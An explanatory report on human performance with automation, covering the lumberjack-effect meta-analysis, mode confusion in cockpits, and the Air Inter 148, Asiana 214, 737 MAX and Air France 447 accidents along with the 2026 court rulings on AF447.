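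Delays in noticing and understanding a fault leave less time to act on it. Suppose a fault does irreversible damage after 30 seconds. An operator controlling the process by hand takes 2 seconds to notice it, 5 to understand it, 5 to choose a response and 12 to carry it out, for a total of 24 seconds. Someone supervising automation, who is just as skilled at choosing and acting, takes 10 seconds to notice the fault and 10 to understand it. That brings the total to 37 seconds, which is too late. If the damage took a minute to develop, both would succeed. Whether the same loss of awareness leads to disaster can therefore depend on how fast the process is.

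Taking over is not always harder after a period of automation. In a separate experiment with 18 people, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three flight tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control, repeating this cycle four times. They found no lasting harm to manual performance. But the handovers came on a fixed schedule and nothing had gone wrong, so people did not have to notice or diagnose a failure.

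### The lumberjack effect

Wickens named the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. A higher degree of automation should improve performance while the automation works and worsen it when the automation fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the main evidence for the effect, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them published with Huiyang Li in 2014.

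Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these conditions from least to most automated, counting a system as more automated if it took on later stages of the task (such as choosing an action as well as analysing information) or had more authority within a stage. It also ranked them by how well people performed, treating conditions as tied unless the difference in performance was statistically significant. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures how well the two rankings agree. It is +1 if performance always improves with more automation, −1 if it always gets worse, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship. The meta-analysis averaged the taus across experiments.

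| Measure | Experiments | Went in the predicted direction | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while automation works | 16 | 12 | +0.51 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | 6 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 5 | −0.29 |

The benefit during normal operation is well supported, but the disadvantage after a failure is less certain. Its p-value was 0.03 in a one-tailed test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.06.

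Using ranks also limits what these numbers can show. An experiment with thousands of trials might find that the recovery rate drops from 95% under low automation to 94% under high automation, and it would score −1 if that difference were significant. Another experiment, with only a handful of people, might find a drop from 95% to 60% but score 0 because the result wasn't significant. An average tau of −0.34 therefore indicates how consistently experiments detected a decline. It does not mean that performance fell by 34%, and comparing it with +0.51 cannot show whether the benefits of automation outweigh its drawbacks. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

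This method can hide real effects as well as exaggerate trivial ones. In one of the 18 experiments, by Metzger and Parasuraman, 20 experienced air traffic controllers tended to perform better manually than with a conflict-detection aid that had become unreliable. The p-value was 0.14, so the meta-analysis recorded no effect.

The most influential result of the meta-analysis is that the costs seemed to be greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that spanned this threshold, tau was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control. The individual results indicate that the second figure comes from only two of the six experiments, with taus of about −0.82 and −1. The same three researchers in Berlin ran both, and two of them co-wrote the meta-analysis. The threshold is plausible, because it fits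 the robot-arm results and people who still choose the actions have to keep thinking about the process, but it needs more independent tests.

### Professional operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four experiments with non-students and found little sign of the lumberjack effect. Only one of the four, which used air traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual control. So when the meta-analysis appeared, there was almost no evidence either way on whether professionals recover less well from failures when systems are more automated.

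Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported a test of eight licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Each crew used a computerised system that helped them follow operating procedures, at four degrees of automation from fully manual upwards. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to find another way to close the line before the reactor lost too much heat and coolant. The degree of automation had no significant effect on how the crews handled this or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it had been predicted to fall.

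Wickens and colleagues gave several reasons why this was not a proper test. The most important is that the valve failed, not the procedure system. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives bad advice. If automation failures include situations the system was not designed for, the stuck valve arguably counts, because the procedure system could not continue to the next step. But it is a mild failure. Complacency should do the most harm when a crew has to discover that the automation is misleading them, and these crews did not face that problem.

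Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This is a good objection to the claim that awareness rose, though it does not explain why the crews' performance did not get worse. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these reports too little weight.

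Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They again found no effect on response time or task performance, and put the statistical power of the larger analysis at 94%. That makes a large effect in this setting less likely. But the objection that the automation kept working still applies, because the added data were of the same kind. Each crew also met a stuck valve repeatedly, so only the first could have been a complete surprise.

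The study did not measure routine performance either, so it could not show the whole trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe an earlier nuclear experiment that did, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance after a failure, on awareness or on workload. But participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, and most seem to have been engineers, although one of the presentation's tables lists them as licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined a 2009 simulator study in which automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. They identified 17 probable episodes in which operators had lost track of the process, but closer analysis did not confirm the decline in performance they had expected.

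A later experiment came closer to the situation the theory describes. Wickens reports combined results from Fitri Trapsilawati's work in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It worked perfectly for several blocks of trials, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send one aircraft into another's path. The participants resolved far fewer conflicts on this first failure than when the aid was right.

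Half of the participants had an extra display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side. It raised their situation awareness and greatly reduced how much the failure hurt their performance, without worsening performance on normal trials. This supports the idea that poor understanding of the situation causes much of the difficulty. Since the display helped so much, the people without it evidently had the basic skill to resolve the conflict. The experiment shows that people are vulnerable to bad advice from a reliable aid. It did not include a failure of less advanced automation, so it does not show that this vulnerability grows with the degree of automation.

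### How far recovery falls

There is good evidence that people sometimes recover badly from automation failures for reasons other than lost skill. Laboratory work also gives moderate support to the idea that recovery gets worse as machines take over more of a task, especially if they choose the actions. It is unclear whether this holds for experienced professionals, because the air traffic results give it some support but the nuclear studies cast doubt on whether the effect is universal. Accident reports often mention lost awareness, but they can't settle the question because they leave out most of the occasions on which a crew noticed the problem and dealt with it.

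The experiments provide less evidence about reliability, which is separate from the degree of automation. An engineer can make an autopilot fail less often without giving it any new tasks. The meta-analysis compared systems that did more or less of the work, and the main complacency experiment found that it mattered whether reliability stayed constant, but detected no difference between high and low reliability. It is reasonable to expect operators who have never seen a failure to do worse than those who see one every week. Whether the benefit of fewer failures outweighs the harm of worse recovery depends on how quickly the probability of recovery falls as failures become rarer, which nobody has measured.

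These experiments recorded late responses, missed malfunctions, collisions with a simulated table and aircraft that came too close together, but they did not measure how severe an accident would be. Worse recovery makes an accident more likely, but its severity depends on other things, such as how much energy the process contains, how many people are nearby and how far the fault can spread.

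## Mode confusion and automation surprises

In the experiments described so far, the automation mostly broke down or gave bad advice. Automation can also surprise its operators when it works exactly as designed, because they think it is set to do something else.

A mode is a setting that determines how a machine responds to its controls. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares cockpit modes to those of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player but turns off the television instead, because the remote was still in TV mode. Mode confusion means acting on a false belief about which mode the machine is in. An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Mode confusion causes many, but not all, automation surprises.

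### How crews lose track of modes

Airline pilots can give a modern autopilot a whole route to follow or just a heading, an altitude or a rate of descent. Boeing 737-300 pilots had at least five ways to change altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this flexibility makes it hard for pilots to keep track of what the aircraft will do.

The same pilot action can have different effects depending on what the automation is doing. In some Airbus cockpits, choosing a lower altitude normally just sets a new target. If the aircraft is already levelling off at the old target, the same action also starts a descent with the engines at idle, in a mode that ignores any altitude limits programmed for the route. Sarter and Woods think this contributed to the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, where the crew did not discover what had happened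 until ten seconds before impact.

Modes can also change without any action by the crew. If a 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb and the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches to another mode to protect the speed, and the rate of climb may change abruptly. The crew has to notice the switch, but the indications they need are spread over several displays, and newer cockpits lack some of the cues that older ones provided. On the A320, for example, the thrust levers stay still when the computer changes engine power.

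Some protections work only in certain modes. During a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, an Airbus A330 with a simulated engine failure switched into a mode for levelling off that had no limit on how far the nose could rise. It lost speed and crashed, as Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, records. (Air France 447 also lost some of its protections, when its flight controls changed to a different control law.)

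### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of them agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots with over 1,200 hours on the aircraft agreed less often. The replies included 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, those with problems to report may be overrepresented.

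The researchers then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They built it around situations that had caused trouble in the survey and in training sessions they had watched. Fourteen of the pilots averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Few had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

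The pilots did much worse on unusual tasks. Just before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the thrust levers forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it mattered. Pilots may also have to leave the automatic approach mode quickly to avoid another aircraft, but seven could not name any way to do so once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals. Later, the researchers cut the radio signal that guides the descent. The corresponding symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some pilots took several minutes to notice.

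These results are better evidence of gaps in the pilots' knowledge than of what would happen in flight. The pilots only described the abandoned take-off, and in a real one they might have felt the levers move and held them back. The researchers had also picked situations they knew were difficult, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights. Still, most of the pilots were experienced, and some had no idea that the gaps existed, including one who said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

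### Air Inter 148

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. In his briefing, the captain had calculated that the plane should descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots set the descent with a knob on the autopilot panel, and a button determines whether the number is an angle or a vertical speed. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, the panel displayed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute, on a path of roughly 11 degrees, and hit a mountain within about a minute. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died.

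The French inquiry could not establish exactly what went wrong, but the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) gives two main explanations. The captain may have forgotten to switch from vertical speed mode to angle mode, or pressed the wrong button. Alternatively, he may have meant to use vertical speed but dialled in the number from his briefing. The inquiry could not rule out a fault that altered the selected value, but thought it very improbable.

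The crew apparently believed that the autopilot had the descent under control. They spent the last minute trying to line up with the runway, because a tight turn had left them off course. The vertical speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber, and the nose was abnormally low. The captain, who had only 162 hours on the A320, looked at the same display 28 seconds before impact. He noticed that the airspeed was high and extended the airbrakes, but did not react to the descent rate. The display's guidance bars were centred because the aircraft was accurately following the selected descent. This would have looked like confirmation to a crew that thought it had selected the right descent.

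Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system. A simulation for the inquiry showed that the alarm would have sounded about 18 seconds before impact. Crews take an average of five or six seconds to react, and the autopilot needs about seven more to stop the descent, so there would probably have been enough time. The inquiry was reluctant to conclude that the alarm would have saved the aircraft, because crews who are sure of their position sometimes dismiss such alarms as false.

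The inquiry criticised how regulators certify autopilots. Test crews had judged that pilots would easily detect and correct a wrong value for the descent, so the certification classed this fault as minor above 400 feet. This in effect assumed a 100% chance of recovery. The inquiry objected that detection is a matter of probability, and that calling a fault "detectable" ignores the occasions when a crew misses it.

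### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. The crew had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was below that, so the autopilot began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, this put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed.

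In a statement reported by GBH's *NTSB Too Much Technology Too Little Training Caused Asiana Crash* (2014), the airline argued that the pilots believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough. But the engines stayed at idle while the pilot raised the nose to slow the descent, and the speed kept falling. The crew could have corrected their belief from the word HOLD on the mode display or from the airspeed indicator, which showed that the aircraft was getting too slow. The aircraft struck a seawall short of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

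A routine step could by chance have prevented the accident. AIN's *Asiana 214* explains that the airline's procedures called for switching off both flight directors (the guidance displays) at the same time. Doing so would have reset the autothrottle and restored its control of speed, but the crew left one on.

Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to maintain speed in this situation. The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling and poor monitoring of the approach. It also found that Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had not adequately explained these complex systems, which made a mode error more likely. A crew should watch its airspeed on a visual approach, but it is natural to watch it less closely when the autothrottle normally controls it.

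### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a new automatic function called MCAS. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the nose seemed too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. If the pilot corrected the movement but the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again a few seconds later.

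On the Lion Air flight, one sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew could not have known why the nose kept dropping. They also had a false stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. The large trim wheels beside their seats turned whenever MCAS moved the tail, but the wheels also turn in normal flight. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the fault. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to alert pilots when the sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which neither crashed aircraft had.

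By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and how to stop it. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheels by hand. After the motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Mode confusion was not the main problem in the two MCAS accidents. The crews at Strasbourg and San Francisco had chosen settings whose effects they could in principle have known, and the automation acted as designed on correct data. MCAS was acting on false data, and the Lion Air crew could not have mistaken its state because they had never heard of it. More attention to the mode display would not have helped either MCAS crew. Boeing could have prevented both accidents by having MCAS compare the two sensors, or by limiting how often and how far it could move the tail, and made such changes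 before the aircraft returned to service.

Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. The Strasbourg inquiry had criticised the same kind of assumption about 25 years earlier. US investigators pointed out in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other warnings that a bad sensor would set off at the same time.

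### Checking for mismatches in advance

Designers can look for some of these traps before anyone flies the aircraft. They write one model of the machine, listing its modes and everything that can change them, and a second model of what the operator believes. A computer then runs both models through the same sequences of events and searches for a sequence after which the two no longer match.

The 737-300's automatic mode change is a simple example. Suppose that in the pilot's model, the autopilot stays in vertical speed mode until someone selects another mode. The pilot selects a steep climb, and both models are in vertical speed mode. When the airspeed then falls too low, the machine's model switches to the mode that protects the speed, while the pilot's model stays in vertical speed mode. The search finds this sequence, and the designers can remove the automatic change, make it more obvious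 or teach pilots about it.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, applied this method to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002). The search found a sequence in which the aircraft climbs through the altitude where the pilot expects it to level off. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also models the display. It checks whether the operator can always tell from the display which relevant mode the machine is in and what it will do next.

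The results depend on how well the analysts guess what operators believe. Rushby's approach might not have caught the Strasbourg error, because the captain may have understood both modes and forgotten to switch. A computer also treats "-33" and "-3.3" as clearly different displays, though a busy pilot may confuse them. (Later A320s show "-3300".) The search can show that a mismatch is possible, but not how often it will occur or how much harm it will do.

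### How often surprises end badly

Gawron lists 26 aviation accidents and incidents from 1972 to 2013 in which automation played a part. In 58% of them the crew had lost track of the situation, in 36% they had trouble getting the automation to do what they wanted, and in 27% they were confused about what it was doing. In 38% someone had selected the wrong mode or disconnected the system by accident, and in 8% the automation had received bad data. Some events belong to more than one group.

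These 26 events cannot show how often automation surprises are fatal, because only events serious enough for somebody to investigate or report get on to such a list. Fifteen were fatal, but the list would be the same whether there had been 1,000 surprises in total, with about one in 70 fatal, or ten million, with about one in 670,000 fatal. The list cannot show a trend either. Twenty of the events date from 1988 to 1996, but many of the entries come from an FAA report published in 1996.

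Surprises on ordinary flights seem fairly common. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* describes a survey by Joris Field in which 145 airline pilots reported an average of two mode confusions a year each. If that is typical, an airline with 5,000 pilots has up to 10,000 a year, or 5,000 if both pilots report each one. Airlines of that size often go many years without a fatal accident, so mode confusions must very rarely lead to one.

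The survey relies on memory and counts only confusions that pilots eventually noticed. Official reports have the same problem. An FAA team found poor mode awareness in only 6% of the reports it studied. According to Gawron, the team suggested that people find it hard to report something they were unaware of. But if the survey misses many harmless confusions, the average confusion is even less dangerous than the survey results suggest.

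Avi-Go also cites a 2013 FAA report that found automation surprise to be a factor in 23% of accidents. The risk per surprise could still be very low, because crashes are so rare that a tiny fraction of a large number of surprises can account for many of them. *A comparison of automation and mechanical related accidents in air carrier operations* (2002) found that mechanical problems made a statistically significant contribution to the accident total from 1983 to 1999, but found no significant contribution from automation problems. The analysis appears to have used only 16 yearly figures, which is too few to rule out a real effect, particularly one involving a handful of accidents.

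Most surprises are therefore poor predictors of disaster, but a surprise that exposes a specific trap in a design is a much better predictor. In 1988, an A320 approaching Gatwick almost landed three miles short because its crew had set a three-degree path while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. Two years later, near San Diego, an A320 pilot selected 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees, and the aircraft went below its minimum altitude before the crew caught the error. Both events are in Gawron's list and closely resemble what probably happened at Strasbourg. On the day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. With the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the electric trim and reached their destination, but they did not mention this in their written report.

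The same slip can thus end in a correction or a crash, depending on the height of the ground, the visibility and who is in the cockpit. Automation can also make a slip more dangerous, because it carries out a wrong instruction as steadily as a right one. A pilot flying by hand could also descend too steeply, but would have to hold the nose down for a minute to produce the descent that one wrong setting caused at Strasbourg. This supports the idea that some individual errors do more harm than they used to, but it does not show that severe accidents have become more frequent, since the same automation also prevents errors.

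Near misses can lead to a safer design only if someone who can change the design learns of them. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that closely matched one of its explanations for the Strasbourg crash. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about them. One airline had already forbidden its crews to use the descent-angle mode because it did not want to pay for the extra training it thought they needed. Another routinely analysed its flight recorders but did not share its findings outside the company. The inquiry considered flight recorders the only reliable source of detailed information on such incidents.

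## The crash of Air France Flight 447

Air France Flight 447 fell into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew about many of the near misses that preceded the crash, though it had not heard about those before the Strasbourg crash. Airlines had told it of 16 occasions since 2005 on which ice or water might have blocked the speed probes of its long-range aircraft in cruise, and every crew had recovered. The evidence fits the explanation that nobody had taught the pilots the manoeuvre they needed better than it fits the common view that the accident proves automation had worn away their flying skill.

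### From cruise to stall

The fullest account of the crash is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with three pilots so that they could take turns to rest. At about 2 a.m. UTC the captain, who had almost 11,000 flying hours, left the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours. The pilot monitoring him had 6,547. They were cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, in cloud and near thunderstorms.

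The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, heated tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The probes feed separate systems, and the flight computers discard a reading that differs too much from the other two, which protects the aircraft against one bad probe. But in some clouds, ice crystals enter all the probes faster than the heaters can melt them, and correct readings are no longer in the majority. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they share a weakness. The ice usually clears within a minute or two.

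At 2:10:05, after the measured speeds had dropped sharply, the autopilot disconnected. The automatic control of engine thrust disconnected a few seconds later. The computers also switched from normal law to alternate law. These control laws are sets of rules that turn movements of the pilot's sidestick into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, so a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft. A stall occurs when this angle becomes so large that air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the wing loses lift. Alternate law provided a stall warning but did not limit the angle of attack.

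The aircraft began to roll right. The pilot flying corrected the roll with rapid movements across roughly the stick's full range, and he also pulled back. Within ten seconds the nose was 11 degrees above the horizon and the aircraft was climbing. At 2:10:16 his colleague said "we've lost the speeds", and soon told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. When the left-hand speed display recovered at 2:10:36, it showed 223 knots, about 50 knots less than before the climb.

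The BEA simulated what would have happened without pilot input. The aircraft would have gradually rolled left, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot therefore had to keep the wings level, but the pilot's inputs were the main cause of the climb.

Starting at 2:10:51, the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling back. The horizontal tail moved automatically to a steep nose-up setting and stayed there. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain returned five seconds later. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack of over 40 degrees. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, still stalled, with its nose 16 degrees up.

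### Why the stall warning stopped

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work. To prevent false alarms, the designers had the computers ignore these sensors whenever all the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. In the deep stall the measured speeds fell below that level, and the stall warning stopped just after the captain came in. About half a minute later the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, but the warning restarted as the measured speeds became valid again.

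This logic may have made recovery harder, especially for the captain, who had missed most of the earlier warning. It cannot explain why the aircraft stalled, because the alarm had already sounded for 54 seconds before it cut out. Nor did the warning return only when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. It came back ten times, and the BEA linked two of those returns to the pilot pulling the nose up.

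Icing had also cut the stall warning short near the start. The angle that triggers the warning depends on speed, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when the aircraft is flying fast. With all three probes blocked, the computers used the much larger angle meant for slow flight. The crew therefore heard two bursts in the first ten seconds instead of a longer warning. Each burst lasted less than a second, which made it easy to dismiss as a glitch.

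### What went wrong in the cockpit and before the flight

The crew noticed the fault within 11 seconds, when one of them said that the speed readings had gone. They had more trouble working out what the aircraft was doing and choosing a response.

Startle probably explains the pilot's excessive first inputs. Lacagnina (2012), in *Sustained Stall*, quotes the investigators as attributing them to surprise and emotional shock. The pilot had already been anxious about the weather, and the captain had not shared his concern. But the investigators did not think startle could easily explain why he kept pulling back on the stick.

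Some of the displays may have misled the pilot flying. The flight director, the guidance bars on each pilot's main display, disappeared when the measured speeds disagreed and returned when two of them matched. For ten seconds from 2:10:26, the bars were set to guide him into a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and for most of the minute after 2:10:42, into a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA could reconstruct the bars' positions but could not tell whether he was following them. Pilots are supposed to switch the bars off when the airspeed is unreliable, but neither did. Around the time the continuous stall warning began, another symbol indicated that the aircraft was speeding up, because the measured speed had jumped as the probes recovered. The pilot flying later reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, which would make sense if he thought he was flying too fast. No instrument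 showed the angle of attack, and none of the failure messages clearly identified the problem.

The two pilots also worked badly together. The captain had left the cockpit without naming a deputy, though he implied that it would be the pilot flying, who was much less experienced than his colleague. Air France left the captain to divide up the work after a failure, whereas Airbus assigned tasks according to who was flying. Regulations did not require special teamwork training for two copilots left in charge. The monitoring pilot read out the failure messages in a disorganised way and then spent time calling the captain back. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

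Air France had been reporting the probe fault to Airbus since July 2008. In the autumn it asked whether a newer probe would solve the problem. Airbus thought this unlikely, but in April 2009 it passed on test results suggesting that the newer probe performed much better. Air France decided on 27 April to replace the probes on all its A330s and A340s, and the first batch arrived six days before the crash. The Flight 447 aircraft still had the original probes. New ones might not have prevented the crash, since Airbus had also told Air France that no probe could remove the risk completely.

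The delay was partly due to an assumption that crews could recover, like the one made in certifying the Strasbourg autopilot. Airbus classed the sudden loss of several speed readings as "major", the second of four levels of seriousness, because crews were trained in the procedure. The European regulator agreed in March 2009 and decided not to make new probes compulsory.

### How often other crews recovered

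The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and A340s from five airlines lost reliable airspeed readings. It had both flight data and crew reports for each case.

| What happened | Flights out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnected | 13 |
| The stall warning sounded | 9 |
| The crew deliberately descended | 5 |
| The crew did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable | 4 |
| The crew demonstrably followed the unreliable-airspeed procedure | 0 |
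| The aircraft left its safe range of flight | 0 |

All 13 crews kept control and later got the autopilot back, but none seems to have followed the prescribed procedure. They mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended slightly, and the ice cleared. In interviews about 17 similar events, many crews said they had not believed the stall warning. Yet the warnings in the 13 flights were consistent with the design. At cruising speed, the warning comes on only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack, and turbulence can set it off.

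These flights suggest that Flight 447 did not have an unusually severe fault. Its left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds in the initial episode, while the longest continuous loss in the earlier events was 3 minutes 20 seconds. The difference in outcome came mostly from what the crew did.

An event in November 2003 resembled the accident more closely, but the investigators left it out of the 13 because they had no crew report. After at least two probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and the pilots responded by pushing forward hard. The nose reached 13 degrees up, and the forces on board varied from almost twice normal gravity to slightly less than zero. The pilots recovered, and the plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

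Crews recovered in all 13 cases, but with so few cases the true recovery probability could be as low as 79% (at the 95% confidence level). Adding the crash to Airbus's list of 16 incidents gives 16 recoveries in 17, or 94%, which is probably too low. Air France crews filed nine safety reports about such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and after the crash the airline found six more incidents in its flight data. If Airbus's list was missing the same share, there were about 27 incidents before the crash, and the recovery probability was about 96%. Ending the count at the crash that prompted it also tends to exaggerate the risk.

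Even 94% is far too low for a fault this common. Nine of the 16 incidents happened in 2008. If nine happened every year and one in 17 ended in a crash, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every two years. Counting unreported incidents would not change this estimate, because it would raise the fault's frequency and lower the risk per event in the same proportion. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one crash in 17 events. The risk per event could plausibly be anything from about one in 700 to more than one in four.

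### Lost skill or missing training

Some evidence fits the idea that the pilots had lost skill through disuse. In the previous six months the pilot flying logged 368 hours but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, so he presumably spent most of that time supervising an autopilot. His wide roll inputs resemble the overcorrections that Bainbridge described in novices and out-of-practice experts. In 2006 an internal Air France commission found that the handling skills of long-haul pilots, and of pilots trained from scratch for the airlines, were sometimes weak.

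However, the two copilots' training records give little sign that they ever learned to handle this situation, so they may never have had the skill to lose. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator during the previous 15 months, but the exercise was set shortly after take-off, in normal law and without any alarms. The copilots' recorded stall training dated from 1998 and 2004, when they qualified on the smaller A320. It covered stall warnings and the vibration that comes before a stall, and their later A330 courses dealt only with differences between the aircraft. The A320 training may not have transferred well, because that aircraft's stall warning threshold is often the same at all speeds and set for low altitude, whereas the A330's becomes much stricter at cruising speed.

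When the continuous stall warning sounded, the pilot seems more likely to have followed his training than forgotten it. According to Lacagnina, pilots typically learned to respond to a stall warning at low altitude by applying full thrust while holding the nose up. He did the same at 37,500 feet, where only lowering the nose could have worked. This training doesn't explain why he first pulled back on the stick more than half a minute earlier.

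The captain had practised a stall at 33,000 feet while qualifying on the Airbus A300 in 1990. He did not recognise this stall either, which could mean that he had lost the skill. But he walked into a cockpit with confusing displays, two frightened colleagues and a warning that was about to stop, so his failure is weak evidence of what he could have done if he had been there from the start.

Neither explanation is enough by itself. Four of the 13 earlier events involved Air France crews, who kept control despite probably having much the same training and spending as much time on autopilot. Weak preparation made a bad response more likely, and startle, turbulence, misleading cues and poor coordination may explain why this crew lost control when the others did not. Missing training is still the better supported explanation, because the records document it. Nobody had measured these pilots' manual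 skill at altitude earlier in their careers, so, as in Casner's simulator study, there is no measured decline.

Automation may have contributed by making thorough training seem unnecessary. Air France's notes for the simulator exercise told pilots that, in all but exceptional circumstances, the computers would reject false speeds and a message would appear. The notes also mentioned that crews of aircraft with traditional controls had lost control after failing to detect false airspeed, so the danger was not unique to automated aircraft. Flight 447 shows how much harm a brief automation failure can do when the crew handles it badly. Showing that automation made such a failure more dangerous would require comparing the crew with crews of less automated aircraft facing the same fault.

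### The court cases

French courts have disagreed about whether failings at Airbus and Air France caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeals chamber sent it to trial in 2021, according to a chronology from Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). The trial court acquitted both companies on 17 April 2023. It found some acts of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

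Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underestimated how serious the fault was, been slow to inform airlines, not provided a suitable stall recovery procedure, and not given crews a message explaining why they had lost their airspeed readings. It found that Air France had not trained its crews for the situation and had made poor use of their reports of earlier incidents. It held that each of these failings certainly, though indirectly, contributed to the deaths, and rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

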